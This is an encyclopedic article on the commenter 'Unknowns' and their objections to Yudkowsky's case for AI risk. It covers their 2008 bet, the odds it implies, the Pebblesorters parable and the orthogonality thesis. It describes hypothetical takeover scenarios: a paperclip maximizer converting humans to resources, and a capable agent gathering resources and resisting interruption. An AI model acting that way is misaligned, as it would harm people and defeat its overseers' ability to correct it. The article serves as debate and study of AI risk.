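# "Unknowns" on Friendly AI: objections to Yudkowsky's case for AI risk

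## Who Unknowns was and what the argument was about

"Unknowns" is the pseudonym of a commenter who spent several years disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligent AI would destroy the world unless its builders took special care. Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and, as the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page notes, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in 2008 was still called the Singularity Institute, or SIAI. The institute worked towards what Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI, an AI whose goals stay good for humanity however powerful it becomes. Unknowns thought the danger was overstated and the plan probably unworkable. In December 2008, Unknowns sent Yudkowsky $10 in return for a promise of $1,000 if a superintelligent AI is built without special care and the world survives.

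Nearly all of this argument took place in the comment sections of two blogs. Unknowns typically wrote a paragraph or two, addressed to one person, about that day's post. The objections are therefore piecemeal, and some do not fit well with others.

### The accounts

The commenter signed as "Unknown" on Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong, the community site Yudkowsky helped start in early 2009, imported his old posts and their comments. It now shows this commenter's comments under the accounts Unknown, Unknown2 and Unknown3. Many of them are older than the site, so the numbering probably comes from the transfer rather than the commenter's choice.

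A fourth account, Unknowns, belongs to LessWrong itself and was active until at least July 2015. Two of its four posts, *A Proof of Occam's Razor* and *Justifying Induction*, date from around 2010. The other two, *Why I will Win my Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* and *Is Belief in Belief a Useful Concept?*, date from around 2015. The posts scored low, from −3 for the one about the bet to a high of 4, although the one on Occam's razor drew 139 comments.

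The evidence that all four accounts belong to one person is good but uneven, and it is strongest for the bet. LessWrong's listing *All of Unknown2's Comments + Replies* includes the comment announcing the $10 and the follow-ups about collecting the winnings, and the Unknowns account later published a post with "my Bet" in its title. In another LessWrong thread, about the bet's terms, the commenter recalled that "someone asked me how much time was necessary" and that a week had seemed enough. That matches the 2008 exchange, in which a reader called Ben Jones asked that question and got that answer. Someone else in the later thread replied that "you two" should clarify the terms in public, treating the commenter as Yudkowsky's counterparty.

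None of this is proof, since anyone could have read the old thread and claimed the bet. Unknowns had included a means of identification in the envelope with the $10 to stop an impostor from collecting. Unknowns told Jones that this would show only that the claimant and the sender were the same person.

The evidence linking the three older accounts consists of cross-references. One concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In a thread listed on Unknown2's profile page, under the post *Amputation of Destiny*, the commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would "be horrified at the results of CEV" while most people would be happy with them. A comment under one of the other two accounts repeats the prediction and adds "like I've said before". Another comment under that account expresses the worry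 that if morality is an extrapolation of one's own desires, every programmer has a duty to build an AI around his or her own. A comment under the third account opens with "As I've stated before" and concludes that everyone else has a duty to stop Yudkowsky from building his.

One person very probably wrote as Unknown, Unknown2 and Unknowns. Two people could easily pick the name "Unknown", and a phrase like "as I've stated before" shows only that the writer claimed an earlier remark. But a second author would have had to share the first one's opponent, vocabulary and favourite topics. A similar idea also appears on both sites. In 2008 Unknown2 argued that a person who hears a prediction of their own behaviour can simply do the opposite, and in 2015 Unknowns agreed, in a discussion of a decision-theory puzzle, that telling people a prediction often makes it impossible to predict them.

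The commenter's identity is still unknown, as the commenter wished, but the arguments do not depend on it. Unknowns mentioned having done some very counterintuitive things in real life, but declined to elaborate because "there would be a risk of revealing my identity".

Many of the comments are easiest to find as fragments. LessWrong's account listings cut off long comments, and stored copies of the old threads often omit commenters' names, so a line by Unknown can run straight into one by Yudkowsky or another commenter. Readers can safely attribute a remark in such a copy to Unknown only if it also appears in an account listing or the exchange makes clear who is speaking.

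Besides AI, Unknowns commented on consciousness, infinite ethics and the philosophy of religion. On all these subjects, Unknowns liked to take a position Yudkowsky already held and draw an unwelcome conclusion from it. When a reader named Psy-Kosh proposed defining God as a unique fundamental entity with something like a will that created the world, Unknown2 replied that this made Yudkowsky a theist, because he believed in one fundamental object, the wave function of the universe, which gives rise to everything else and produces definite results, as a will does. The argument is half-joking, but Unknowns used the same method seriously on AI.

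### The setting in 2008

Yudkowsky wrote very quickly that year, and his AI arguments were mixed in with posts on many other subjects. According to a chronological list on LessWrong's old wiki, he moved from a long run of posts on quantum physics to the nature of minds and morals. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* and *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* are adjacent in the list, and a long series on metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and what makes them true) starts at about the same point. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, *Magical Categories* and *Dreams of Friendliness* followed later in the summer. In these posts Yudkowsky argued that an AI's values could be utterly foreign, and they drew many of Unknown's comments on morality.

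The dispute with Hanson ran at the same time and peaked in November and December. Hanson accepted that machines would one day surpass people but doubted that a single project could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson's interest shows in two of the opening posts, which consider "UberTool", an imagined company whose tools help it make better tools. The two men debated live some years later, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

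The bet grew out of this debate, which began in the comments on a post about forecasting methods. LessWrong's later repost, *SEQ RERUN: Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, dates the original to 9 December 2008. Yudkowsky published something on each of the next six days. At that pace, a commenter had a few hours to make a point before the discussion moved on, which partly explains why Unknown's objections are so short.

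### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky spread his case over dozens of posts. Put together, and in a form that its defenders would accept, it runs like this:

1. People can build a superintelligence, an AI clearly more intelligent than any human being, and sooner or later somebody will.
2. It may arrive by fast takeoff, which means that an AI rises from below human ability to far above it within days or weeks by improving itself. The debaters' slang for this was "FOOM".
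3. Its goals need not resemble human goals.
4. An AI that is merely indifferent to people would still use up what they need to live.
5. So its designers have to make it Friendly beforehand.

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave three reasons to expect a fast takeoff, each short enough to fit on a T-shirt. Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months with humans doing the research, and it could grow faster once computers do it. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains in design yet achieve vastly more, which suggests that small improvements around the human level greatly increase what a mind can do. And humans have only about four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, whereas an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times more hardware. Yudkowsky said he would not find such a slogan convincing by itself. He kept the reasons short to check that his argument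 did not depend on every detail being right, and he thought any one of them could produce a fast takeoff even if the other two failed.

The same post introduced the antiprediction, Yudkowsky's word for a forecast that sounds bold but follows simply from not favouring a small, familiar set of outcomes. His example was a man who, asked about his chances in a new lottery, answered "fifty-fifty", since he would either win or not. Telling him that he will lose sounds like a strong claim to knowledge, but it only requires counting the tickets properly. Yudkowsky likewise antipredicted that aliens would have no sense of humour, because minds with one are a tiny fraction of possible minds, and people notice only that fraction because their own minds belong to it. He also applied the idea to the timescale of takeoff.

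The claim about goals later became known as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky (2016) put it first in a numbered list when the economist Bryan Caplan asked why anyone should worry about this disaster in particular. His version includes the claims that an agent can reason about means in the service of any compact goal, that AIs are "not automatically nice", and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who truly grasps a moral fact is thereby moved to act on it. If it were true, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reason its way to behaving decently.

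Indifference is dangerous because of what Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence, in a list item that Caplan (2016) reprinted in his reply. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving anyone alive would mean fewer paperclips. Many casual rebuttals miss that the argument doesn't require malice.

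Speed also affects whether mistakes can be fixed. A slow-growing AI with bad goals would still be a problem, but its makers could watch it, find the fault and try again. A fast takeoff removes that chance, which is why the last step includes the word "beforehand". Defenders of the argument on LessWrong added that nobody can ask a superintelligence which code to build it from, because the code has to exist before it can answer.

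In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel summarized the argument fairly: an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably have a hard takeoff, and the result will probably be one of the vast majority of minds that do not fit the "complex, fragile human value system". He thought the reasoning held together if one accepted the premises, but he accepted neither the premises nor the conclusion.

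The word "probably" occurs twice in Goertzel's version, and it matters how such qualifications combine. Yudkowsky liked to point out that a claim with several independent supports is more likely than any one of them, and he argued for fast takeoff in this way. The overall argument, however, requires all four premises to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a 90% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then gets about 66%, which is frighteningly high for the end of the world but far from certain. A critic could lower it a lot by showing that just one premise is weak.

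### Which steps Unknowns disputed

Unknowns agreed that superintelligence is coming. The comment that led to the bet begins "When someone designs a superintelligent AI", not "if". In another comment, Unknowns called it extremely unlikely that Yudkowsky's AI would be the first, "simply because so many other people are trying". Unknowns also seems to have agreed that an AI indifferent to human values would be dangerous. When discussing Yudkowsky's story about the Babyeaters, an alien species whose morality would appal most humans, Unknowns greatly preferred a universe with Babyeaters to one filled with paperclips.

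Unknowns mainly attacked the claim about goals, arguing that people who set out to build a machine they can talk to will give it a morality like their own "without even trying". This was an unusual objection. Caplan, who was skeptical of the danger, readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky largely about how fast and how concentrated the change would be. Unknowns' objection concerns which minds human programmers are likely to produce. It does not require denying that an alien mind is possible in principle, so the orthogonality thesis alone does not answer it.

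Unknowns also disputed how fast AI would progress. Unknown2 wrote that Yudkowsky's "basic error regarding the singularity" was the planning fallacy, the common habit of underestimating how long a project will take. "Singularity" here means the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. In another comment, Unknowns suggested that progress might be very slow and that Hanson would turn out to be right.

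Unknowns also objected to the proposed remedy, arguing that no human could ever prove mathematically that a superintelligent AI will behave well. This objection doesn't challenge any of the four premises, and it makes the outlook worse for anyone who believes them, because it removes a safeguard without reducing the danger. Unknowns could make this argument cheerfully only because of the other objections, since the proof is unnecessary if human-built AIs will mostly share human values anyway.

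## The $10 bet with Yudkowsky and the odds it implies

The bet began in the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, which Yudkowsky ended with some tests of how strongly he believes a prediction. One test is how much he worries about having to "write an excuse" if the prediction turns out to be wrong. Unknowns predicted that the first person to design a superintelligent AI would not be Yudkowsky and would pay no attention to Friendliness, and that the world would not end. When that happened, Unknowns wrote, "it will be interesting to hear Eliezer's excuses".

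Yudkowsky asked whether Unknowns expected money to be worth anything in that situation. If so, he would happily take $10 now and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the scenario came about. In a bet like this, the pessimist has to be paid first because nobody can collect after the end of the world.

In the reply, listed under the name Unknown2, Unknowns agreed to send the $10 and told Yudkowsky that "your overconfidence will surely cost you on this occasion". Unknowns also admitted to updating "a very small amount" towards Yudkowsky's position, because his willingness to bet was a surprise. That seems reasonable, since offering to bet at 100 to 1 suggests more strongly than talk alone that he means what he says about doom.

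Ben Jones jokingly asked whether putting identification in the envelope made Unknown "now Known", and whether Yudkowsky would shift the odds in his own favour by donating the $10 to the Singularity Institute. More seriously, Jones asked how long the world had to last and what would count as an AI. A reader called Cameron promised to pay $1,000 in gratitude if still alive and "relatively free" several weeks after the release of an unfriendly superintelligence. Somebody pointed out that the promise would be informative only if Cameron sold it to the highest bidder. Another reader asked how Unknown would ever prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness, which is still the hardest question about the bet.

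Unknowns later asked whether the money had arrived, so that Yudkowsky could not claim "20 or 30 years from now" that it never had. Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered in the thread. The closest thing to confirmation is LessWrong's *bets registry*, a list of members' bets, which describes the $10 as "paid in 2008" and puts the bet under "Bets decided eventually". Whoever wrote the entry believed that Unknowns had paid, but the entry is not confirmation from Yudkowsky. He appears to have treated the bet as live, since Unknowns, in a later LessWrong discussion of OpenAI, reported Yudkowsky's view of what "superintelligence" means "for the purposes of our bet".

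### The dispute over the terms

In 2010 a LessWrong member asked, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, whether the institute's arguments rested on evidence or only on "a coherent internal logic". The post drew more than 500 comments. In one, Unknowns remarked that, according to Yudkowsky, a superhuman AI without Friendliness was guaranteed to destroy the world within a week. When someone asked what guarantee that was, Unknowns replied, "With a guarantee backed by $1000."

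Another commenter objected that the bet contained no such time limit, and the text supports the objection. Yudkowsky's post mentioned a week only as the time an AI might take to rise from below human ability to above it, which does not include destroying humanity. He had guessed that a takeoff would need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, and a two-gigahertz processor performs 10^15 in about six days.

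Unknowns replied that the one-week answer to Jones was based on Yudkowsky's own earlier statements, and that Yudkowsky "never contradicted this" and so had accepted it by default. Silence is weak evidence of agreement from someone who was publishing a post every day. Unknowns made a better point that nobody can win the bet without some time limit, since Yudkowsky could always say that the world had not ended *yet*. But a one-week limit strongly favors Unknowns. If an AI spent two years preparing and then killed everyone, Yudkowsky would owe $1,000 after the first week despite being right about nearly everything that matters.

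The objector also called the bet "underspecified", asking whether attention to Friendliness meant any attention to safety or a design that people could trust at any level of power. The objector also asked whether the AI had to beat ordinary humans, humans with whatever enhancements then existed, or even uploads (human minds running on computers). Unknowns replied that "superhuman" meant everyone would agree that the AI was more intelligent than any human being alive at the time. This is stricter than the 2008 version, in which the AI only had to be "clearly more intelligent than any human being", because one stubborn skeptic could now block payment. Unknowns conceded that attention to Friendliness "might be more problematic to determine", but argued that merely keeping an AI "mostly boxed", or cut off from the outside world, would not satisfy Yudkowsky's idea of it.

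Yudkowsky set the bar for superintelligence higher still. In *Superintelligent*, a reference page last updated in 2016, he reserves the word for a machine that beats all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, or performs perfectly where nobody can do better, as in tic-tac-toe. According to Unknowns, who found this suspicious, Yudkowsky applied much the same standard to the bet. Unknowns imagined an AI that people already call human-level but that is still worse than they are in 500 areas, and catches up in one after another. Either it suddenly acquires "magical powers" near the end, or it becomes a superintelligence with the world "still going on as usual". A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that some areas matter more than others. If the last few include long-term planning or the design of better AI, catching up there could change a great deal.

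### What the odds imply

Let q be the chance that somebody builds such an AI without attention to Friendliness, and s the chance that the world then survives. Unknowns pays $10 and on average gets back q × s × $1,000. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth taking if q × s exceeds 1%. If q is 50%, s only has to exceed 2%.

Interest raises the threshold, because Unknowns could have invested the $10 instead. At a real return of 3% a year, $10 grows to about $18 after 20 years and $24 after 30.

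| Time until payment | q × s must exceed | s must exceed, if q is 10% | s must exceed, if q is 50% | s must exceed, if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring interest | 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 20 years at 3% | 1.8% | 18% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 30 years at 3% | 2.4% | 24% | 4.9% | 2.7% |

Accepting the bet therefore shows very little about how safe Unknowns thought AI was. Someone who put q at 50% and gave the world a 5% chance of surviving would still make a small profit on average, even after waiting 30 years.

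We can infer more about Yudkowsky's confidence from his offer. He should expect to lose money unless he puts q × s *below* the same threshold. If he thought there was a 50% chance that somebody would build a careless superintelligence within 30 years, he should have put the chance of surviving it below about 5%. He could have been more hopeful about survival only if he thought such an AI was unlikely or very distant. In an exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, he put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". This milder-sounding figure also allows for futures in which nobody builds such an AI.

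This assumes that both of them calculated the odds, and for $10 they may well not have. A public bet with a well-known opponent is worth $10 for the fun alone. Yudkowsky risked $1,000 at some distant date and got to show that he was serious.

His question about the value of money matters too. A superintelligence that left people alive might make them so rich that $1,000 meant little to them, and adjusting for inflation does not correct for that. Suppose the payment would matter only a tenth as much to either bettor as in 2008. Unknowns would then need q × s to exceed 10%, before interest, and Yudkowsky could have made the offer while believing it was almost that high. With q at 50%, he could have given the world nearly a 20% chance of surviving.

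### The probabilities Unknowns stated

At the turn of 2009–10, in LessWrong's *New Year's Predictions Thread*, Unknowns gave a 10% chance of winning the bet within the next decade. This estimate of q × s for those ten years is far above the break-even point. It implies that s was at least 10%, since q cannot exceed 100%, but it does not otherwise limit the danger. A 10% chance of such an AI with certain survival gives the same product as a 50% chance with a 20% chance of survival. The decade passed without a superintelligence, which is consistent with a 10% forecast.

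A reader named Baughn replied, giving a 98% chance that such an AI would make things worse and an 80% chance that the damage would be "nonrecoverable", and added "I kinda hope you're right". On those numbers, Baughn should have wanted Unknowns' side of the bet, because if the world survives about one time in five, q needs to be only about 5% before interest.

Elsewhere Unknowns expressed confidence in words rather than odds. The original 2008 comment states each part of the prediction without qualification. In an argument about proofs of safety, Unknown2 suggested it might be easy to show that an AI was "unlikely" to turn the universe into paperclips, "just as it is unlikely that I will kill myself". In another comment, Unknowns thought it "very likely" that the first AI would judge moral claims true or false as people do.

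The strongest statement dates from January 2017, when someone posting as "entirelyuseless" claimed to have made the 2008 bet, in the comments under a post by Caplan. They called it "quite certain" that any future AI would be "nonaligned", roughly the later word for not Friendly, and just as certain that the world would survive. Their main doubt was whether there would be any superintelligence at all. If the writer was Unknowns, as seems likely, s was close to 100% and almost all the uncertainty was in q. The title of the 2015 post about the bet, *Why I will Win my Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, shows the same confidence.

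There is no known percentage estimate from Unknowns of the chance of catastrophe. Someone in the 2008 thread put the chance that a single AI suddenly takes off and kills or enslaves everyone at less than 1%, but that person appears to be Hanson, since the writer was replying to a remark about Hanson's own estimate. The writer added that even a 1% risk is serious.

### The charge of overconfidence

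Unknowns had already accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence in a discussion of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky had noticed that his own estimates were inconsistent. He did not believe he could make a million statements as safe as "the LHC will not destroy the Earth" and be wrong only once. Yet he would rather let the LHC run than accept a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth.

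Unknowns argued that this made Yudkowsky's preferences circular. In the example, someone picks at random from a million statements that Yudkowsky believes equally firmly, including the one about the LHC, and destroys the Earth if the chosen statement is false. If Yudkowsky expects ten of the million to be false, the random pick carries a risk of ten in a million, so he should prefer the lottery. He trusts the LHC statement exactly as much as the others, so he should consider running the LHC as bad as the random pick, and therefore worse than the lottery. But he has said he prefers running the LHC to the lottery. Unknowns called this a money pump because someone with circular preferences will pay for each swap and end up back at the start, poorer.

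Unknowns also suggested that the inconsistency came from overconfidence. On this view, Yudkowsky's count of likely errors was his best estimate of his own uncertainty, and his choice about the lottery was the same estimate distorted by overconfidence. The gap between them, a factor of ten in the example, would then measure the overconfidence. The idea is clever, but the error could equally be in the count. Nobody has a clear picture of a million statements, and a guess about how many are false may be less reliable than a direct judgment about one accelerator.

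The method is easier to apply to the bet, where the numbers are smaller. If Yudkowsky was 95% sure that a careless superintelligence would end the world, he should have been able to make twenty forecasts of that kind and expect only one to fail. That is a demanding standard for forecasts about a technology that does not exist. His betting record lends some support to the charge of overconfidence. LessWrong lists a $25 bet he lost by predicting that strong evidence for the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, would not appear in a 2014 physics review. In 2016 he lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol. A few lost bets prove little, especially without the odds, and he lost the AlphaGo bet by underestimating an AI.

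### The bet with Caplan

Those losses led to a better-known wager, whose terms Caplan set out in 2017 in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 up front and will get back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own talent for losing, and warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

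Without interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of doom by 2030 exceeds 50%. At a real return of 3%, $100 grows to about $147 over the 13 years, and the threshold falls to roughly 27%. At 5.5% the money doubles, so Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that rate. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

The terms fix much of what the 2010 critic disliked about the older bet. The bet has a deadline, and Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then. A mutually agreed third party decides unclear cases. Caplan can collect even if no superintelligence arrives, whereas Unknowns gets nothing if AI progress stalls.

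In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 in 2030 if the world hasn't ended. The bet has less than four years to run, so at 3% interest Colburn breaks even if the chance of doom is about 44%. This is a much clearer statement of belief about the near future than the 2008 bet.

### Whether the 2008 bet has come due

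As of December 2026 Unknowns has not won, because nobody has built an AI that meets either side's definition of superintelligence. The best systems outdo leading experts at some intellectual work, including parts of research mathematics. But their abilities are uneven, and people still direct much of their work and do some open-ended tasks better. They therefore fall short of Yudkowsky's standard, which covers basically every domain. They also fail the 2010 test, because not everyone agrees that they are more intelligent than any human. *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?* objects that people have begun to use the word for systems that beat most humans at specific tasks, and asks whether the chess computer Deep Blue would then qualify. If it did, the first condition was met years before Unknowns posted the $10.

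The condition about Friendliness would be harder to apply. In 2008 Unknowns specified designers who worked "without paying any attention" to it, which does not describe today's leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ researchers to work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Under a literal reading of the 2008 wording, Unknowns would not get the money if one of these companies built the first superintelligence. On the stricter reading from 2010, Friendliness requires goals that stay good at any level of power. No developer can yet show that its methods achieve this, so Yudkowsky might have to concede the point.

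The commenter's summaries of the condition changed over the years. In the predictions thread it became "not being deliberately created for Friendliness", and in the 2017 comment it was "nonaligned". The 2017 wording depends on how the AI turns out, regardless of what its designers tried to do. This could lead to a dispute, because if a superintelligence arrives and everyone lives, Yudkowsky can say that it must have been aligned.

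The world's survival counts towards the bet only once a superintelligence exists, and by Unknowns' reckoning the money would be due a week later. Of the three parts of the 2008 prediction, the claim that the first builder would ignore Friendliness now looks the weakest. If that claim is false, Unknowns could lose the $1,000 even if the world is unharmed.

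## Whether an AI built by humans would come to share human values

Unknowns expected the world to survive mainly because humans would build the first superintelligence and would find it hard to build a mind very unlike their own. Unknowns made this argument in a few short comments from 2008 and, in a different form, in the later post about the bet.

### The Pebblesorters

In August 2008 Yudkowsky published *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable about a species whose passion is making "correct" heaps of pebbles. Readers can work out that a heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, but none of the Pebblesorters can say what makes a heap correct. At first they made mostly small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles, and could not tell whether larger ones were right. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 (7 × 13) correct, and his followers made more like it. Over the following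 centuries educated opinion turned against 91, and the Pebblesorters scattered all those heaps. They also fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, the two factors of 1,957.

The Pebblesorters then consider building an AI, and some trust that a smarter mind will naturally make better heaps. One reader took the story to mean that belief in an objective morality is dangerous for AI builders, because they will expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover that morality and won't bother to make the machine Friendly.

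Unknowns drew the opposite conclusion from the parable. A superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they had never noticed it themselves. So "as long as they programmed the AI to make 'correct' heaps", it would never make a heap of 8, 9 or 1,957 pebbles. Unknowns argued that people who build an AI that can communicate with them will likewise give it a morality similar to theirs "without even trying".

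The claim about understanding is plausible, since a mind far better than ours at finding patterns should be able to find this one. But the condition is hard to meet, because Pebblesorters who cannot define "correct" cannot simply program it in and would have to teach the machine from examples. Suppose they show it every heap from 7 to 48 pebbles and tell it which ones they approve of. The rule "accept any heap that doesn't divide evenly by 2, 3 or 5" gives the right answer for all of these heaps, but it also accepts heaps of 49, 77, 91 and 1,957, none of which is prime. If training happens to give the machine this rule as its goal, the machine may later realize that its makers meant primes and still have no reason to change it.

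A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* replied that nobody doubts a superintelligence will know what people want, but "it might not care". Another reader pointed out that Unknowns was smart enough to see that 8 is an incorrect heap, and asked whether Unknowns would now devote a lifetime to sorting pebbles. Yudkowsky agrees, and holds that working out what humans value is useful to an AI whatever it is trying to do.

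When LessWrong reran the post some years later, a commenter responded to Unknowns' old remark with a story. A Pebblesorter elder says that the AI will make correct heaps because their correctness is too obvious for anything so smart to miss. A human visitor also expects correct heaps, but on the grounds that primes are so basic to mathematics that a powerful mind could hardly fail to notice them. The visitor may have good grounds for switching the machine on, but the elder has none. The commenter argued that we are in the elder's position on human morality. Even the visitor's argument shows only that the machine will recognize primes, not that it will make prime heaps.

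Unknowns has a fair answer to the question about devoting one's life to pebbles. Pebblesorters did not build the human reader, and a Pebblesorter engineer would be unlikely to set out to make a machine indifferent to heaps. The dispute is about whether the engineer's values would get into the machine as a by-product of making it useful.

### Conversation and imitation

In another comment, Unknowns explained how that might happen. Human brains judge moral claims "true" or "false" just as they judge other claims. Unknowns accepted that some possible minds do not, but argued that the first AI very likely will, because its programmers will be people "who are imitating their own minds". They would also find it very hard to talk to an AI that didn't, and Unknowns assumed that conversation was one of their goals.

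The argument from selection is sensible. Programmers keep the designs that work and discard the rest, and they would consider a machine broken if it couldn't understand a sentence like "you shouldn't have done that". This rules out many alien minds without relying on moral philosophy.

But it does not settle what the machine would consider moral. The Pebblesorters also judge their moral claims true or false, and they would sincerely call "13 is correct" true. Judging a moral claim true also does not guarantee acting on it. Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, could discuss right and wrong at length, yet he killed three people with homemade bombs.

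A LessWrong commenter, whose name is missing from the copy of the thread, later tried to close this gap. The commenter imagined an AI that makes paperclips and has heard 100 billion statements from one person, each of which turned out to be at least 99.999% likely to be true. That person now tells the AI that it would be good for it to stop. The commenter argued that anything intelligent enough to converse can understand the claim, will almost certainly believe it, and so will stop. This was not conclusive, the commenter admitted, because the AI could reply that nothing is good for it except making paperclips, but in practice abstract reasoners seem to treat claims about what is good like other facts about the world. The commenter also suspected that "maximize paperclips" was too complicated a goal for anyone to program directly, and that workable AIs would start with much simpler values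 and learn everything else.

The article's author agreed that a paperclip maximizer was an unlikely accident, but worried more about simple goals such as "maximize knowledge". Such a goal is probably much easier to specify than human kindness, and an AI that pursued it without limit could be very dangerous. On this view, the most likely bad outcome is an AI that resembles a sociopath, who understands people perfectly well. Another participant asked why a near miss should be fatal, given that people's values already differ and "we are all near misses to each other". That is a good question, although humans have roughly equal powers, which limits how much harm most of them can do.

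In a discussion of infinite ethics, Unknowns had accused opponents of what Yudkowsky calls anthropomorphic optimism, the assumption that a rational process must reach the conclusions one favours oneself. Unknowns risks a similar mistake in expecting a machine to acquire decent values because its makers have them, but does at least offer a mechanism, since programmers choose what to build.

Even a machine that started out with human values might not keep them. Yudkowsky warned in *Growing Up is Hard* that people who enhanced their own brains might not notice their goals gradually shifting. Unknown2 replied that this already happens to everyone, and that people tend to be happy about it because they judge the new goals by those same goals and see an improvement. This is a convincing description of growing older, but it is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could be just as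 pleased with a change that was terrible for everyone else.

### The post about the bet

*Why I will Win my Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* argues that an AI consists of material parts and can only follow physical laws, so its "goals" will be a description of what it perceives itself to be tending towards. On this account, an AI behaves in certain ways, notices the pattern and calls it a goal, rather than starting with a goal and looking for ways to achieve it.

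In a comment on the post, a reader responded by replacing "AI" with "human" throughout the argument. Humans also consist of parts that obey physical laws, yet they often have goals that go against their current tendencies. Someone observing a smoker who wants to quit, for example, would see a tendency to smoke, even though the smoker's goal is to stop. The reader asked what property of AIs, absent in humans, would make the argument apply only to machines.

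Unknowns would probably have denied any such difference. In a 2015 discussion of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two after someone has predicted the choice, Unknowns treated people and machines alike. An AI that read "one-box" in its own source code would still take one box, and so would a person whose genes determined that choice. The person might decide on two boxes and then feel a sudden desire for one, but "it feels just like a normal choice". By the same reasoning, the smoker's wish to quit is one physical tendency competing with others.

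That makes the view consistent, but it removes most of the reassurance. If every wish counts as a tendency, the argument doesn't show which tendencies an AI will have. The chess engine Stockfish only follows its program, and it can still beat Magnus Carlsen. A machine that tends to get a job done despite obstacles may also tend to gather resources and resist interruption, however its goal is described. The argument supports Unknowns only if the builders give their machine modest tendencies and these stay modest as it becomes more capable, and Yudkowsky doubted that this would happen.

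### Possible minds and probable ones

Unknowns' concession that other minds are possible brings the objection close to the orthogonality thesis without contradicting it. The thesis is easiest to see in a simple planner, which chooses the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P is the planner's estimate of how likely each outcome *o* is if it takes that action, and U is how much it values the outcome. Intelligence improves P and the search for good actions. Someone could replace a U that values human happiness with one that values paperclips, and the rest of the planner would work as before.

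*General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis for theoretical agents. It argues, roughly, that an extremely intelligent algorithm could exist with any given goal system, setting aside whether we could build it in practice. The essay excludes goals that are too complex to represent and goals about the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

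Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals". Its example of a hard goal is to make a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number computed from a description of some part of the world, take a certain value. An agent with this goal would struggle because nobody knows how to achieve it, and so would anyone hired to do the same job. In an Arbital discussion, Yudkowsky suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in technology. He was answering a skeptic who had complained that the case for the thesis included no plausible way for it to be false, but who also said most plausible failures would be "bad news". If some goals make a mind less capable, humane goals could be among them.

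Moral internalism, which Yudkowsky rejected in his list for Caplan, is a more direct objection to the thesis. *Superintelligence 9*, from a LessWrong reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, notes that this objection conflicts with David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Bostrom argues that an agent's final goals could be strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs, so his reply does not rely on Hume's theory, which may be wrong.

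Unknowns did not need to refute the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns only which minds are possible. Arbital explicitly does not extend it to every architecture or every way of building an agent. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* made a related distinction. The linked post had treated the thesis as a claim that engineers can cleanly separate an AI's goals from its core intelligence. The commenter took it to mean only that for any goal, some possible AI would pursue it, and noted that people who argue that doom is likely usually mean something more.

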